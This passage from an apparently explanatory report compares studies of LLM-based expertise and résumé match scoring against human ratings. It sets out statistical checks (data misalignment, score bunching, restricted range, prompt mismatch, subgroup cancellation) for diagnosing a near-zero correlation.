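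Random scores would have succeeded for only 6.6% of proposals, so GPT-4o mini's scores contained a lot of information, but they were too generous for this task. A quarter of the scores were 75 or higher, which is about 95 reviewers per proposal on average, and the highest score was 95. Picking one person from so many high scorers requires finer distinctions than the model made. Word matching also benefited because authors tend to reuse their own vocabulary.

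The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers used reviewers' self-reported expertise instead. Their measure, NDCG, is higher when a method ranks experts near the top of a proposal's ten assigned reviewers. Word matching scored 0.832 (margin of error 0.014) and GPT-4o mini scored 0.811 (margin of error 0.011). Even a poor order scores well above zero. If one of the ten reviewers is an expert and the rest have no relevant expertise, a random order averages about 0.45 and the worst order gets 0.29. The difference between the two methods is therefore somewhat larger than it looks, but much smaller than in the first test.

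GPT-4o mini is a small, old model. Amado Olivo and colleagues write that exploratory tests with the latest reasoning models from OpenAI gave similar results on the first test, but they give no figures, so this is only weak evidence that newer models have the same problem. They left those models out of the formal comparison because the temperature can't be set to 0, which makes the scores harder to reproduce. That is a reason to run each match several times and report the spread.

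### Résumés and jobs

Matching applicants with jobs is closer to the Harvard task in one respect, because a résumé, like an investor's biography, describes a career rather than listing papers. In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (2025), Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate 736 real résumés against the jobs the applicants had sought. The prompt contained no examples and asked for separate ratings from 1 to 5 for work experience, skills, education and certifications, with reasons.

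The human ratings came from trained students rather than recruiters. Four students rated each résumé, and the researchers used the average. Three people with recruiting experience also rated 60 of the résumés, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the students'. The students also agreed closely with each other, after meetings to settle the criteria for each job. Noise in the human ratings is therefore an unlikely reason for the model's modest results, shown here as Pearson correlations:

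| Quality rated | Overall correlation | Lowest for any job type | Highest for any job type | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.57 | 0.48 (sales) | 0.68 (accountant) | 0.23 |
| Skills | 0.38 | 0.34 (project manager) | 0.47 (accountant) | 0.02 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.28 (accountant) | 0.59 (project manager) | 0.15 |
| Certifications | 0.34 | 0.08 (sales) | 0.57 (engineer) | 0.04 |

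The kappa values are mostly close to zero because the model was too lenient on skills and too strict on certifications. The correlation of 0.08 for certifications in sales is the closest to the Harvard result in any of these studies. With 179 résumés, its 95% interval runs from about -0.07 to 0.22.

The students and GPT-4 Turbo may have disagreed partly because they applied different rules. When a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3, for meeting the requirements, and GPT-4 Turbo gave a 1. This difference lowers scores only for some applicants and some jobs, so it can change the ranking, which a uniform shift would not.

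The researchers then tried three longer prompts on 198 résumés where the model and the students had differed by at least two points. For certifications, the number of exact matches rose from 34 to 108 when the prompt spelled out the scoring criteria, to 119 when it also divided the task into steps, and to 122 when it included a rated example, so most of the improvement came from the criteria. For education, adding the example lowered the number from 110 to 88. Some of the improvement for certifications would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked résumés whose first scores were far off, and at a temperature of 0.5 even the original prompt would probably have produced closer scores on a second try.

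Other studies of recruitment report much stronger agreement, but their figures measure other things:

- *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) cites average scores of 7.68 from human resources staff and 7.76 from DeepSeek-V3 as a sign of high agreement. Two sets of scores can have the same average and opposite orders. The paper also describes the correlation as strong, which is the relevant evidence.
- *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 (p = 0.0137) and takes it as strong support for its LLM judge. Each data point is one of eight recruiters, not a match. The correlation shows that recruiters who agreed more often with the majority also agreed more often with the model. It could be just as high if the model agreed with all eight only slightly more often than chance.
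- *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that a small version of GPT-5.2 agreed with recruiters on 924 of 927 values, or 99.7%. The recruiters saw the model's answer first and could confirm or change it, and they gave feedback only on selected candidates. The paper itself says that this isn't accuracy against an independent standard.

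Some studies replace the human ratings with those of other models, as Xu and colleagues did for the résumé-screening system AutoScreen-FW. Their three models gave differing verdicts on 39% of the résumés. The researchers see this as a realistic imitation of disagreement among recruiters, but it doesn't show that any of the models agrees with a recruiter. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of how well résumés fit jobs and, where hand-labelled scores were available, subtracted them to check whether the models' errors were correlated. The ratings themselves were strongly correlated among larger models from the same company.

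### Tests without human ratings, and newer models

Another approach is to construct résumés so that the better candidate is known in advance. Castleman and Shen (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, did this for a range of jobs and found that many models could not consistently pick the more qualified candidate.

Roy and colleagues used the same approach in November 2026 with four recent open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. All four responded to missing or added qualifications, so it would be surprising if they showed no signal at all, as happened at Harvard. The intended order is an imperfect standard, since the fifteen experts who checked the résumés agreed with it 81% of the time on average.

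The scores also changed for reasons unrelated to the job. Roy and colleagues put different names on the same résumés and found no significant overall difference between the groups of surnames they compared. But individual scores could change a lot with the name. GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé for an IT job 85 under each of two names. After the researchers removed two required qualifications, it gave the résumé 55 under one name and 78 under the other. The researchers looked for such cases afterwards, so the example doesn't show how common they are. Frequent changes of this size would scramble the order of similar candidates even if the model treated every group equally on average.

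None of these studies includes results for the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Most of the evidence on match scoring comes from models at least one generation old, so it may understate what the newest models can do.

### How unusual a correlation of zero is

The results can't be averaged, but each can be compared with what random scores would give on the same test:

| Task | Human standard | Model | Measure | Model's result | Random scores | Word matching |
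|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition judges and start-ups | 105 ratings by staff and researchers | GPT-4o | Tau-b | -0.02 to 0.02 | 0 | not reported |
| Choosing between reviewers (LR-Bench) | 212 comparisons of self-ratings | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max | Loss (lower is better) | 0.27 to 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Suitable or unsuitable reviewer (LR-Bench) | 610 self-ratings | Qwen3.5-Plus, direct prompt | Tau-b, two levels | 0.35 | 0 | not reported |
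| Telescope proposals | One nominated reviewer for each of 435 proposals | GPT-4o mini | In the top 25 of 379 | 51.5% | 6.6% | 79.5% |
| Résumés and jobs | 736 résumés, four student raters each | GPT-4 Turbo | Pearson correlation, by quality | 0.34 to 0.57 | 0 | not reported |

The zero correlation at Harvard stands out from these results. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than GPT-4o, matched astronomers with proposals far better than chance, and the older GPT-4 Turbo reached moderate correlations on résumés. The Harvard result therefore probably doesn't mean that language models are generally unable to judge expertise. However, the models in the academic tests had lists of recent papers, which are much more specific than short biographies.

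Zero correlation may be more common than the published record suggests. An organiser who tries a prompt, finds no correlation and gives up has little reason to write a paper. The Harvard result appeared only in an appendix to a paper about a different, successful system. The telescope study mentioned its tests of newer models in a single remark, without numbers. Companies that sell recruitment software also have an incentive to publish high agreement and withhold low agreement.

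Some results may instead understate how well language models can score matches. The papers on RATE, MERIT and rubric scoring each present a new method, and a simple prompt to a language model is one of the baselines it has to beat, so the researchers had no incentive to spend weeks improving that prompt. RATE and MERIT also come from the same four people and use the same ratings, so their results for language models are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

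Researchers often look for selective publication by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. That requires many studies with a common measure, but match scoring has only a handful of studies, and they use almost as many different measures. We therefore don't know how often an organiser would get a correlation near zero. Running word matching on the same ratings takes only minutes, and doing so in every test would at least show whether a poor result is specific to the language model.

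## Why the correlation can be zero, and how to find the cause

Running word matching on the same ratings shows whether the language model alone did badly, but not why. A correlation near zero can come from the code, the prompt, the profiles, the human ratings or the choice of matches. In several of these cases, the model may still be able to judge expertise.

Reading the prompt isn't enough to explain a zero correlation, because the correlation also depends on the text that reaches the model, how the model interprets the question and what the human raters had in mind. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge scored people's work on three tasks, and three human raters scored a sample of it using the same rubrics. Despite the shared rubrics, Spearman's rho between the model's scores and the raters' average was only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for inventing acronyms, compared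 with 0.58 for image generation.

The checks below start with the ones that take the least work. The first few need no new human ratings, while some of the later ones require people to rate more matches. Several causes can be present at once, so finding one is no reason to skip the remaining checks.

### Errors in the data

Human ratings and model scores are often in separate files that a program has to join. If the program sorts one file but not the other, each match gets some other match's score. Tau-b is then near zero however good the model is, even though each list looks normal on its own. If the program scrambles only some of the rows, the expected Pearson correlation shrinks in proportion, so scrambling half of them lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25.

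Repeated identifiers cause a similar problem. Narayanan warns that in the collection of 1,600 news summaries, each identifier belongs to a source article and is shared by 16 summaries. A program that treats it as unique to each summary silently reduces the 1,600 summaries to 100. Matches labelled only by start-up would be lost in the same way. Counting the rows before and after each join catches this error. Narayanan also checked the downloaded copy by recalculating the agreement between raters and comparing it with published values.

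If 1 is the best rating on one scale and 5 is the best on the other, tau-b changes sign but not size, so the correlation is clearly negative rather than zero. A reversal brings tau-b close to zero only if it affects about half the ratings, for example because one of two raters misread the form. Calculating tau-b separately for each rater would show this.

Failed parsing is harder to notice. The program has to find a number in the model's answer, and it needs a rule for answers that don't contain one. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives those answers the lowest possible score, and replaces any score above the maximum with the maximum. The paper states this, but an organiser who borrows code may not know that it contains such a rule.

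Even a few unreadable answers can weaken the correlation if the program records them as low scores. Suppose a model's scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the program records a 1 for a random 10% of matches because it couldn't read the answers. The false 1s raise the standard deviation to about 1.18, and a Pearson correlation of 0.50 falls to about 0.31. An unexpectedly large number of 1s is a sign of this problem. Organisers should save the model's raw answers, count the unreadable ones and treat them as missing.

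Some programs also shorten prompts that exceed a length limit. Narayanan set the program to cut from the beginning, so an overlong prompt would lose the start of the news article and keep the rubric. If a prompt begins with the start-up's description, the same setting could remove that description. Cutting from the end could remove the competition judge's profile, and every judge would get much the same score for a given start-up. Printing the longest prompts exactly as the model receives them will show whether anything was cut.

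Changing models partway through scoring can also distort the order, because some models score more harshly than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models that graded essays from a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. A change like this appears in the file as a jump in the average score where the new model starts.

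Planted matches test the whole process. The organiser writes five obviously good matches and five obviously bad ones, gives them human ratings of 5 and 1, and scatters them through the original files before any processing. If the final scores were unrelated to the matches, the chance of all five good ones scoring above all five bad ones would be at most 1 in 252. If the planted matches fail this test, the likely cause is the code or a badly misunderstood prompt. Passing rules out errors that affect every row, but not faults in a few rows, and it doesn't show that the model can tell a 3 from a 4.

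### Scores bunched on one or two values

The next check is a cross-table, which counts how often each human rating occurs with each model score. This invented example has 100 matches, 20 at each human rating, and a model that never gives a 1 or a 2:

| Human rating | Model gives 3 | Model gives 4 | Model gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
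| 5 | 1 | 17 | 2 |

Tau-b is 0.17 with a p-value of 0.05, but the result depends entirely on the 13 matches the model didn't give a 4. If it had also given a 4 to the two matches in the bottom right corner, tau-b would have been 0.12. With so few informative scores, a model with some ability to judge match quality can easily produce a null result.

In a cross-table, counts concentrated along the diagonal from top right to bottom left suggest a reversed scale, and counts concentrated along both diagonals suggest two groups with opposite trends. If every row has roughly the same distribution across a wide range of scores, the model is using the scale but its scores are unrelated to the ratings.

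Bunching is common when a model scores one item at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested models on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and a smaller model, InternLM2.5, did so in 16.9%. Ties were widespread because, according to the paper, most responses look good when the model has nothing to compare them with.

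Compressing scores into a narrower range doesn't by itself change their order. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. A 1,000-point scale still leaves room to tell essays apart after such compression, but on a five-point scale, a model whose underlying averages run from 3.6 to 4.4 gives every match a 4 after rounding.

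The probability-weighted average is therefore the first thing to try. If it produces a clear correlation where whole-number scores did not, the rounding was losing information. If its correlation is also near zero, bunching is not the main problem.

Changing the numbers on the scale is another easy test. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five-point scales running from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7, and found that agreement with human ratings depended on the numbers used. On a scale from 3 to 7, a 4 is the second-worst score. A model that still gives most matches a 4 is probably biased towards the digit rather than judging the match.

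### A sample with too little variation

A restricted range means that the tested matches vary less in quality than the matches the model will score in use. The errors in the model's scores stay about the same size while the real differences shrink, so the ranking depends more on the errors.

Psychologists know this problem from entrance exams, where they can compare exam results with later success only for the people who got in. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants and admitted the top 20% on combined test results and school grades. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted. They cite Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected. An organiser makes the same mistake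 by testing a model only on past assignments, from which someone has already removed the poor matches.

If u is the standard deviation in the sample divided by the standard deviation among all matches, a Pearson correlation of r among all matches becomes

r(sample) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

in the sample. This is a rearrangement of a correction formula by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) set out in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. It assumes that the relationship follows a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.50 into 0.28. The formula can't turn a positive correlation into zero unless the sample has no variation at all.

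Researchers sometimes blame a restricted range without enough evidence. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 practising managers rate ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | Spearman's rho | Claude's average | Managers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the justification | 0.92 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
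| Keeping to the constraints | 0.90 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.70 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| How easily managers could act on it | 0.53 (p = 0.115) | 4.10 | 4.61 |

The paper attributes the weak last result, a correlation of 0.53, to scores near the top of the scale, which left little difference to rank. That may be right, but the managers' average for keeping to the constraints was even higher, and the correlation there was 0.90. Claude's average on that quality was much lower, so its scores had more room to vary. Standard deviations would be better evidence than averages because they show how much the scores did vary. With only ten decisions, chance could also explain the difference between the two correlations. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.15 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.53 and 0.62 to 0.98 for the one of 0.90.

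A narrow sample also makes human raters look unreliable, because their errors stay the same size. The managers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.16 on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all 16 managers' ratings would still have a reliability of about 0.75, which helps explain how Claude could reach an overall correlation of 0.72 with that average.

Calculating the ceiling within each part of the data shows how much of a low correlation comes from rater error. Cumlin did this for a program that rates the quality of speech recordings. Across 2,500 clips, the program's correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 and 0.56, so rater error accounts for only part of the drop. The rest could come from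 a weakness in the program or a narrower range of quality among those clips.

An organiser can test for a restricted range by having people rate a small random sample of all possible matches, then comparing the standard deviation of those ratings with that of the original ratings. Word-matching scores give a rough first indication because a program can calculate them for every possible match. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* cautions that correcting for a restricted range is legitimate only with accurate estimates of both standard deviations. Rating more varied matches is safer than correcting the old result.

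The right range of match quality in the sample depends on how the organiser will use the scores. If software has already excluded everyone from the wrong industry, the model only needs to choose among plausible judges. A low correlation in a sample of plausible matches is then a fair result, and adding obviously bad matches would make the model look better than it is.

### A prompt that asks a different question

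Even good model scores can disagree with human ratings if the prompt and the human scale measure different things. The question in the Harvard prompt was whether the judge had technical expertise in the venture's area, while the human scale referred to the judge's expertise more generally. An investor who has sold software to hospitals for years may have plenty of relevant expertise without being able to build software.

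Suppose overall fit is the average of technical and commercial expertise, which have equal variance and a correlation of c with each other. If a model's scores measured technical expertise perfectly, their correlation with overall fit would be √((1 + c)/2). Even if the two kinds of expertise were uncorrelated, this would be 0.71, which is far from zero.

The choice of matches can make the problem much worse. In the simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, test results and school grades were unrelated among all applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted, because applicants with poor test results needed excellent grades to get in. Past assignments could have the same pattern if administrators chose judges who were strong in either technology or business. With c at −0.71, the perfect technical scorer's correlation with overall fit falls to 0.38. A mismatched question can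 therefore weaken a correlation severely, but it brings the correlation close to zero only in extreme cases or in combination with other causes.

To check, the organiser can give the model the raters' exact instructions, including the description of each rating, and have it score the same matches again. A more direct test is to have a few people answer the model's original question. If their answers correlate well with the ground-truth ratings, the difference in wording can't be the main cause.

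The same wording doesn't guarantee agreement, though: the experts and crowdworkers who disagreed about the news summaries had the same instructions.

### Profiles that lack the relevant facts or bury them

If the human raters knew things that the profiles don't mention, no prompt can recover them. The best check is to have a second group of people rate the matches from the model's text alone, which can turn out in three ways:

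- If the second group agrees with the ground truth and the model doesn't, the text contains enough information and the fault lies with the model or the prompt.
- If neither agrees with the ground truth but the model agrees with the second group, the text probably lacks something that the original raters knew.
- If nobody agrees with anybody, the text may be too thin to judge, or the question too vague.

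With 50 matches, the test will usually detect a tau-b of about 0.3 or more. The people in the second group shouldn't know the judges or look them up.

Too much text can also be a problem. *MERIT* varied the number of publications in a reviewer's profile and trained its embedding program separately for each number. The program put 72.9% of comparisons in the right order with one publication, 75.9% with three and 73.0% with five. The paper suggests that one publication gives too little information about a reviewer, while five include work that is barely relevant. The evidence is modest, since the gap between one and three publications when choosing between reviewers is about six comparisons out of 148. A language model may also cope better with long profiles, because an embedding program has to compress the whole profile into one list of numbers.

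General overlap can also hide the expertise that matters most. *MERIT* describes a paper on searching documents with hashing, a technique that turns texts into short codes. A hashing specialist gave themselves a 5 for it, and a researcher who works on document search more generally gave themselves a 4. RATE, an earlier program by the same team, scored the generalist slightly higher (0.736 against 0.727), perhaps because more of the general vocabulary matched.

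Two quick experiments need no new human ratings. The organiser can replace each competition judge's profile with that of a random other judge and score the matches again. If most scores stay the same, the model makes little use of the profiles. The organiser can also cut each profile down to the biography and areas of expertise. A higher correlation with the short version suggests that the other fields were making the scores worse, although the difference needs its own test.

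### Groups whose trends cancel

A correlation can be zero because two opposite correlations cancel out. Suppose a model's scores have a tau-b of 0.3 with the human ratings for 50 consumer start-ups, and −0.3 for 50 healthcare start-ups with the same average scores. Tau-b for the combined list is then about zero. The negative correlation could occur because the model gives higher scores for scientific credentials, while the raters preferred people who had brought a medical product to market.

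The test is to calculate tau-b separately for each track, each rater, and short and long profiles. This also reveals errors from pooling different people's self-ratings. But small groups often produce opposite signs by chance. If a useless model is tested on three tracks, there is a 75% chance that the three correlations won't all have the same sign. With 35 matches per track and five-point scores, the correlations for two tracks have to differ by about 0.37 for the difference to be significant. An organiser who tries many ways of dividing the data will eventually find one that seems to explain the result, so a surprising split needs to be confirmed with new data.

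If none of these checks finds a problem, the remaining explanation is that the model can't judge this kind of fit from this kind of text. The next step is to run the same prompt on a stronger model.

### How moderate problems add up

The correlation can be zero even when no single cause is severe. Suppose a model's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with true match quality over all possible matches. The organiser tests the model on 105 matches that vary half as much in quality as the full set, and the human ratings of those matches have a reliability of 0.6.

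1. The restricted range lowers the correlation to 0.50 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25), or 0.28.
2. Errors in the human ratings multiply this by the square root of the reliability, √0.6, which leaves 0.21.
3. For normally distributed scores, *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the expected tau as (2/π) × arcsin(r), with the angle in radians. A Pearson correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a tau of 0.14.
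4. With five-point scores on both sides, the standard error for 105 matches is about 0.078. A true tau of 0.14 would then be statistically significant only about 42% of the time.

A reasonably useful model would therefore fail this test more often than it passed. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, a straight-line relationship with even scatter, independent matches, and a model that doesn't share the raters' errors. The 42% is slightly too low, because the third step ignores ties and tau-b tends to be a little higher than tau when scores are grouped into five levels. If neither set of scores had ties, the figure would be about 55%.

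The reliability of 0.6 must come from the tested sample. If the organiser had measured it on a full range of matches, reliability in the narrow sample would be lower. In the full range, true differences would account for 0.60 of the variance and error for 0.40. Halving the standard deviation of true quality would cut the first part to 0.15 and leave the second unchanged, so reliability would drop to 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27. Tau would then be about 0.09. The *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses a formula that makes the same adjustment in the other direction, from a narrow sample of employees to a full one.

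### Which explanations fit the Harvard result

Xi and colleagues ran none of these checks on GPT-4o, or at least report none, because its scores were a small part of their project. Their paper contains some relevant facts, but each explanation also needs an assumption that the paper doesn't confirm:

| Possible cause | What the paper shows | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | A bug affected the hybrid components, and the team found it only after the competition | A separate error affected GPT-4o's texts or scores |
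| Bunched scores | No count of GPT-4o's scores | GPT-4o gave most matches the same score |
| Restricted range | No description of how the team chose the 105 matches | The matches were of similar quality |
| Different question | The prompt asks about technical expertise, while the human scale covers expertise in general | The raters gave much weight to business experience |
| Missing or buried facts | Some profiles were very short, others drew on up to 35 fields, and the raters knew the competition well | The raters used facts outside the text, or GPT-4o overlooked facts inside it |
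| Opposite trends | Three tracks, but only one tau-b per prompt | GPT-4o's scores ran against the human ratings in at least one track |

The published p-values narrow the possibilities a little. If the model's scores were as bunched as those in the cross-table, the standard error with 105 matches would be about 0.087, but the few-shot result implies a standard error of at most about 0.079. Bunching that heavy is therefore unlikely with the few-shot prompt, provided the test used all 105 matches and whole-number ratings. The formula treats model scores and human ratings alike, so nearly all the matches having the same human rating is also unlikely. The results for the other two prompts are too imprecise to rule out heavy bunching.

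A restricted range and noisy ratings would not fully explain the result either. If the true tau were 0.14, as in the combined calculation, a test of this size would give 0.02 or less only about 7% of the time. If it were 0.09, the figure would be about 18%. These causes may have contributed, but something else probably kept the correlation low too, unless GPT-4o's scores had little relation to match quality. Misaligned rows would produce a correlation of about zero with all three prompts, so they are worth checking for first, though nothing in the paper suggests that the rows were misaligned.

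It is unclear whether the profiles contained enough information to judge a match. The ensemble's scores, which came from the same kind of text, were within one point of the human rating for 85% of the matches used to fit it. That doesn't show the text was sufficient, because a program that always answered 3 would be within one point of every match rated 2, 3 or 4. It would reach 60% if the raters had used all five ratings equally often, 74% with the mix of ratings in LR-Bench, and 85% if only 15% of the ratings were 1s and 5s. Conversely, Claude's scores in the managerial study had a tau of 0.61 with the managers' average, though only 57.5% were within one point of it.

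The assignments are better evidence. On the track where staff and software worked independently, staff made 234 matches and the software made 228, out of 1,254 possible ones. They had 93 matches in common, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 43. Some of the excess could come from both methods relying heavily on the same versatile judges. The competition judges also rated the shared matches 4.10 on average, compared with about 3.8 for matches that only one method had chosen. So the 2025 profiles probably contained some usable information, which makes it less likely that missing facts alone explain GPT-4o's failure. But the form had changed that year, and the GPT-4o test may have used older profiles.

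No single cause is established. The evidence that the prompt is to blame is no stronger than the evidence for several other causes, though the prompt is easy to suspect because it is the only part of the test readers can see. The team could narrow the list of causes in a day by making a cross-table, reading the raw prompts and running a few planted matches.

### Repairs and a fresh test

Each finding calls for a different repair, and a new prompt is the right one in only some cases:

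| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Planted matches fail | Fix the join, the text limit or the parser, then score everything again |
| Scores are bunched, but weighted averages correlate with the ratings | Use the weighted average, or average several runs |
| The sample is much narrower than the matches in use | Have people rate matches drawn at random from those the model will face |
| The model and the raters answered different questions | Agree on one definition and use it for both |
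| People who see only the text also fail | Collect better profiles, for example by asking judges what they could assess |
| Short profiles work better than long ones | Remove the fields that don't help |
| Trends differ between groups | Find out what the raters valued in each group and describe it in the prompt |
| Everything passes except the correlation | Try a stronger model, or use word matching or embeddings |

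The organiser can legitimately fix a proven data error and recalculate the correlation on the same matches, because they would have made that correction whatever the result. Other repairs involve choosing among several versions, and the version that performs best on the original matches will do so partly by luck.

The original matches are still useful for finding the fault. Once the organiser has chosen a prompt, a readout and a version of the profiles, people should rate a new set of matches without seeing the model's scores. These matches should preferably involve judges and start-ups that were not in the first set. The organiser then runs the model once with the chosen setup and reports the resulting tau-b with its interval, even if it is lower than the tau-b that led to the choice.
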